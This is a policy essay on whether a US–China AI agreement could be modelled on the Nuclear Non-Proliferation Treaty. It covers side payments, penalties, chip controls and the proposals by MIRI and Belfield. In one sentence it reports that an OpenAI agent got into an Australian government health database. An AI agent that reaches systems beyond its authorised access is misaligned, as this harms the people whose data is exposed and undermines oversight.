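In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. On 23 September 2026, at the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States instead proposes cooperation among chosen partners. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered countries partnerships among free-market economies and urged them to see AI as an opportunity first,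 according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

China called for shared global governance at the same Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not object to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. That position commits Beijing to little for now, since no proposal before the UN would send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. It also wins China goodwill among states that resent American control of chips. Nobody will know how much oversight China would accept until someone offers it a binding text.

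The United States is hostile to the UN track but willing to talk to China. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel only three days after Kratsios spoke. The country with the strongest models refuses to negotiate an inclusive agreement, which is a more immediate obstacle than shallow rules. A later president may change course, but for at least two years an inclusive agreement on frontier AI would probably not include the United States, which would defeat its purpose.

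### What breadth adds to durability, and what it adds to fairness

The chairs of the Global Dialogue wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that AI is too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). These claims are about legitimacy, the idea that people who have to live under rules should have a say in them.

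Legitimacy helps an agreement last when the state that wants a say could also undermine the limits. A Gulf government with tens of thousands of chips may respect a cap it helped write but evade one that two foreign powers announced. A country with no chips or AI companies could do little damage, so its claim to a seat rests on fairness. That claim is still strong, because its citizens would bear the consequences if the two powers chose badly.

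States that use AI but do not build it can also help with enforcement. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no formal way to report such an incident and no right to hear about others. This also hurts the two powers, because the first evidence that a safeguard has failed may appear in a third country.

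Such states have used their ports to enforce rules on oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. From 1978 the rules required special ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain or turn away ships without a certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite. To enforce the rule, a country needed only a port where the ships wanted to call.

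Governments that build no AI could likewise bar companies from selling models without an audit certificate. The more countries did this, the more a company would lose by evading the audit. This rule would work best against American and Chinese companies that sell abroad, but it would do nothing about a secret military training run or a model that anyone can download for free.

Many states mainly want rules on subjects that the two powers might ignore. Protecting children was a recurring theme of the first Dialogue. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told delegates that by some reports 99% of deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) are sexual and 96% target women and girls. Others asked for access to AI, which billions of people still lack.

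Adding these subjects to a frontier agreement could help it last by giving more states something to lose if it collapsed, just as offers of assistance attracted members to environmental treaties. It would also give delegations more to disagree about, and a dispute over deepfakes could delay an urgent change to a training cap. Separate agreements would avoid that delay. A separate rule against deepfakes would not make a limit on training last longer, but the people deepfakes harm would still have good reason to want one.

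## Could two powers agree first and bring others in later?

Two powers could settle the hardest terms between themselves and then invite every other country to join, which would spare them a negotiation among 190 governments. The United States and the Soviet Union did something close to this in the 1960s with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### How the superpowers wrote the treaty

The idea of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which raised it at the United Nations in 1958. The General Assembly unanimously called for one in 1961, but little happened until the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute about West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles that several allies, including West Germany, would control jointly, and the Soviet Union refused any treaty that left room for it. The United States gave up the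 fleet, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had wording for the central promise, that no nuclear power would give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they were still arguing about it.

The other countries at the conference could not change the central promise, but they got something in return for accepting it. The 1967 drafts had no end date and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The final treaty would run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. It obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and it promised every member access to civilian nuclear technology. To take effect, it needed ratification by the two superpowers, Britain and any 40 other states, which it had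 by 1970. No other single state could block it, whereas a few holdouts still keep the nuclear test-ban treaty from taking effect.

The NPT was open to every state from the first day, so it never ran as a two-power agreement. The treaties in which the two superpowers limited their own weapons never added any members except states that succeeded the Soviet Union. The NPT therefore shows that two rivals can write rules for many others, but it is weaker evidence that a pact limiting the rivals themselves would attract new members. An AI agreement would have to set rules for other states and also attract them to a pact that limits the two powers.

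### Side deals and penalties

Many states would not have joined the nuclear nonproliferation regime for the treaty's terms alone. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, sorts these states by what it took to get them to join.

Mexico, Peru and Senegal did not want a bomb, and joining the treaty gave them American fuel for research reactors. Sweden was undecided. Its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. A treaty that covered West Germany removed most of Sweden's reason to build a bomb.

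Other states needed their own deals. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. The United States blocked the sale by threatening to stop supplying a reactor that South Korea was building and promising to keep American troops in the country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American money and mediation helped persuade Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons left on their territory.

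India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nuclear exporters penalised states like them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries, including both superpowers, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports.

A side deal lasts only as long as its promises are kept. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine has stayed in the treaty, but any state offered a similar bargain today has reason to ask for more.

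### The price of joining

Verdier uses a model to explain why the superpowers paid some states and left others out. In it, each state is in an arms race with one neighbour. If neither builds the bomb, each gets 0. If both do, each loses c, the cost of building it. If only one does, it gains z at the other's expense and still pays c.

The superpowers offer a payment, a, to any state that gives up the bomb, and impose a penalty, d, on any that refuses. Suppose the neighbour has already disarmed. A state that joins gets a, while a state that stays out and arms gets z − c − d. Joining is worthwhile if

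a ≥ z − c − d

If the neighbour is armed instead, the payoffs differ but the condition is the same. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 4 and d = 2.

| Loss to an armed rival (z) | Payment needed (z − c − d) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | Joins without payment |
| 10 | 4 | Joins with a side deal |
| 30 | 24 | May be cheaper to exclude |

Whether the founders would pay the third state to join depends on what they would gain. Suppose they value its restraint at 15, and punishing it for staying out would cost them 1. They would then pay up to 16 for it to join. Its price is higher than that, so they would leave it out and punish it.

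The model also shows why the superpowers did not put a more generous offer in the treaty. A common text gives every member the same terms, including those who would have joined for less. Suppose 20 states need a payment of 1 and five need 4. Offering 4 to all 25 would cost 100. Offering everyone 1 and the five another 3 each would cost 40, plus the cost of negotiating five side deals. The side deals are cheaper if each costs less than 12 to negotiate.

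This condition covers only the decision to join. Verdier gives a separate condition for deterring states from joining and then cheating, which depends on the chance of getting away with it and the punishment for getting caught. In the second row, if inspectors would catch only half of all cheats, the punishment would have to be at least 8, four times the penalty for staying out. Verdier concludes that founders who raise the penalty for staying out must also punish cheating more severely, because the higher penalty brings in states that want the bomb more and are harder to keep honest.

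Verdier tested the theory on 157 countries up to 2002. At any given time, a country with a long-running military rivalry was 41% less likely to join than one without, and a superpower's promise to defend a country made it 71% more likely to join. But his first test found no significant effect of either. The effects appeared once he treated the members of a defence pact between the United States and Latin America separately. He did so because they had joined more slowly than the theory predicted, which he could not readily explain. The statistics therefore give the theory moderate support.

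His account of what happened when the penalties weakened is more useful for AI. From the late 1970s the suppliers' group did not meet for thirteen years. France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to sell fuel plants that the United States, Canada and Australia wanted to restrict. Between 1977 and 1991 countries joined the treaty at about half the rate of other periods, and Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea, all treaty members, began to cheat. Iraq's secret programme employed 7,000 people. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, France and Germany agreed to restrict exports again and more states joined the treaty. The Cold War ended at the same time, so the tighter export controls were not necessarily the only cause of the improvement.

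### How two enemies came to act together

Verdier treats the superpowers as a single actor but does not explain how they managed to act as one. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain this in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Maddux (2017) introduced reviews of that article and three others in *Article Review Forum 68*.

Coe and Vaynman argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would give up the bomb if they expected others to do the same. A few wanted it anyway, and the superpowers restrained them. Neither superpower wanted to do this alone. If Washington had cut off a friendly government for seeking a bomb, Moscow could have offered it help, and Washington would have lost an ally for nothing. So the superpowers reached a private understanding not to take advantage of each other in this way. Until well into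 the 1960s, each had thought it would gain more by letting certain allies get the bomb. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became much harder to manage.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that explanation. He thinks the superpowers changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made both sides vulnerable and eager to reduce tensions in Europe. In his view, Moscow worried mainly about a West German bomb rather than a Chinese one. He adds that the superpowers enforced the rule selectively. Moscow didn't criticise India's test in 1974, since West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India could help to balance China. Washington put aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help. The historian Elisabeth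 Roehrlich asks how earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s, fits this account.

The objections do more to weaken the account of why the superpowers began to cooperate than the account of how they did it. Both accounts matter for AI. American and Chinese companies compete to supply AI to the same countries, so each government would have to turn away customers whom the other could supply, and the two would need the kind of understanding that Coe and Vaynman describe. If Nuti is right that equal vulnerability produced that understanding, the American lead in AI gives Washington less reason to seek one than it had in 1968. The political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States on nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union did, and nobody has tested that on AI either.

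### What the bargain achieved and what it left undone

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Many of the rest never wanted them, though Sweden, South Korea and several others could have built them and did not.

The states that stayed out mostly fit Verdier's model, since India, Israel and Pakistan all had dangerous neighbours. But India also objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else, and it asked the nuclear powers to disarm. Verdier treats disarmament as a concession the superpowers would not make. He adds that it would have undermined their other deals, because they could no longer have promised to defend allies with nuclear weapons.

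The nuclear powers plainly preferred the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits on other states to its call for their own disarmament. The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. When the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, the other members had some leverage. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for promises that included a test-ban treaty, which has still not taken effect. They could not use the same leverage again. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

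Members have also failed to agree on a final text at three NPT review conferences in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, most recently Iran. Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, blamed Israeli and American actions in an interview with Kommersant. Six months after the 2026 conference, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three main parts of the treaty's bargain.

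The loss of joint enforcement is more serious than a failed conference, which does not end the treaty. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how that loss happened. Russia helped to negotiate the 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear programme and supported sanctions on North Korea. Since invading Ukraine, it has depended on both countries for weapons and resists pressure on either. China buys more than twice as much oil from Iran as it did before 2020 and has hindered new sanctions on North Korea. The United States abandoned the deal with Iran in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The institute argues that cooperation would still serve all three powers, as it did during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

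When the great powers stopped working together, the roughly 190 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take their place. The members could keep the treaty in force and honor their own commitments, but they could not make North Korea disarm.

### A US–China council that others could join

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply a similar plan to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty borrows heavily from the NPT.

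The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other states later, particularly those with leverage over AI development. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and sets the detailed rules. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some 2025 models exceeded. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. The most powerful unmonitored group would need about two years at full speed to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

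Only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that trained a forbidden model would first face sanctions, and the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice but would have to hand over its large groups of chips or permanently disable them.

Negotiators worry that members of a large agreement can block urgent changes, and the draft solves this problem. The council alone could amend the treaty, and the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, so a hundred other members could not stop either change. But this means two governments could rewrite the other members' obligations without their consent. Those members could only recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, whereas NPT members at least got to decide in 1995 how long to extend their treaty.

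The founders, China and the United States, could also each veto surprise inspections of their own sites, because the council decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect each to rely on its own intelligence services as well, which is realistic but leaves other members dependent on what two rivals choose to tell them. France or India might accept such terms if they feared superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do. They might also ask for a seat on the council, and each new seat would add another veto.

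The proposal treats its founders more strictly than the NPT did. The training ban applies to them too, whereas the NPT let the superpowers keep nuclear weapons that other members agreed not to acquire. But American and Chinese companies would still own the strongest existing models, and other countries could not train anything to match them. If the ban lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might have to, those countries would probably resent this inequality as much as India resents the NPT.

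Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will for this today, but they sketch one possible gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration. The second stage adds confidential exchanges about the most dangerous systems, and other states could begin voluntary disclosures then. The two powers would next test chip-monitoring methods on each other before the formal treaty. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September resembles a small part of the second stage.

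### A core without China

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI, would start with the United States and the allies that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He expects its inspection agency to leave China out at first because of US-China rivalry, export controls and fears of spying. China could get chips again if inspectors could confirm that it met the common standard, an option the current export controls do not offer.

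This plan could start sooner, since it needs the active help of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The advanced chips it covers make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so most industries would be unaffected. But it would not bind China, one of the two countries that any limit on frontier AI most needs. If China learned to make and export enough good chips, it could also supply anyone the allies refused, as France and West Germany did for buyers of nuclear plants in the 1970s. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years or even decades away. An allied group could last that long, but a council that included China would remove the rival supplier.

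Belfield expects some of the resentment that the NPT produced. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many chips and might object to losing access because their rules did not satisfy Washington. Washington's November controls have already required exporters to seek licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and Brazil. With a common standard, those countries would at least know what they had to do to get the chips without a licence.

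### What the two powers could offer and withhold

Verdier's formula gives a rough idea of how much an AI agreement would have to offer.

| | NPT | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for every member | Civilian nuclear technology and fuel | Advanced chips and access to strong models |
| Extra offers for reluctant states | Defence guarantees, troops and aid | Guaranteed supply, help with cyber defence or a seat on the council |
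| Penalty for staying out | Restrictions on nuclear exports | No chips, and possibly no access through the cloud |

AI has much more civilian value than nuclear technology. A country that lost access to reactor fuel could make electricity in other ways, but a country cut off from modern chips would fall behind in many industries at once. If that raised d from 2 to 20, the state in the last row of the earlier table would need a payment of 6 instead of 24.

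But the same civilian value makes it more expensive to comply. Hospitals and companies didn't need the bomb, but a state that stops training large models may be giving up an industry. If that raised z from 30 to 40, the payment would go back up to 16. Negotiators could reduce what states give up by exempting safe uses. Scher and colleagues would allow larger training runs for medicine and self-driving cars if the technical body approved them.

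Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, because Beijing would not let it sign as a state. Taiwan is not an NPT member, yet it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement for AI.

Software is harder to withhold than uranium. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, which someone has to produce, but anyone with a copy of a model can make a thousand more in an afternoon. The two powers could therefore withhold only their next models, and they would have to stop releasing them openly. Access to Chinese models is a weak incentive to join while Chinese companies publish them for free.

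It is also unclear what would replace the defence guarantees. South Korea could give up its own bomb because American troops and weapons protected it. A state that gave up training frontier models would want an equally firm promise of access to someone else's. After Anthropic was forced to withdraw two models in June, a careful buyer would want that promise in writing and a second supplier. A council that included China could offer two suppliers, provided they did not cut off a customer together.

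### How long "later" can be

France and China already had the bomb when the NPT took effect, and they did not join until 1992. The treaty could go 22 years without them because building a bomb was slow and costly for other countries. In AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would catch up with the US and China perhaps two years after the two halted.

Waiting would also increase the payments needed to bring other states in. Even at the slow end of Barnett's estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If c falls at the same rate, from 4 to 1.3 and then to 0.4, the first state in the earlier table, which would have joined for nothing, needs a payment of about 1.7 after one year and 2.6 after two. The penalty from losing chips, d, would also fall towards zero, because nobody can withhold chips once a dangerous model needs only a few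 ordinary ones. The state that needed a payment of 6 when d was 20 would then need close to 30.

The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this by slowing the fall in cost. They would work only if the countries with the best researchers obeyed them, and some of those researchers work in Britain, Canada and France.

The founders would therefore have to invite some countries before finishing their own agreement. They would need the makers of chips and chip equipment almost immediately, since the penalty for staying out depends on them. Countries with large data centres or strong AI companies would have to follow within a year or two. Most others could wait decades, as Cuba did before joining the NPT in 2002. Verdier's model of paired rivals implies that neighbours who distrust each other might have to join together. Argentina and Brazil, which had long stayed out of the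 NPT, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and both had joined the treaty by 1998.
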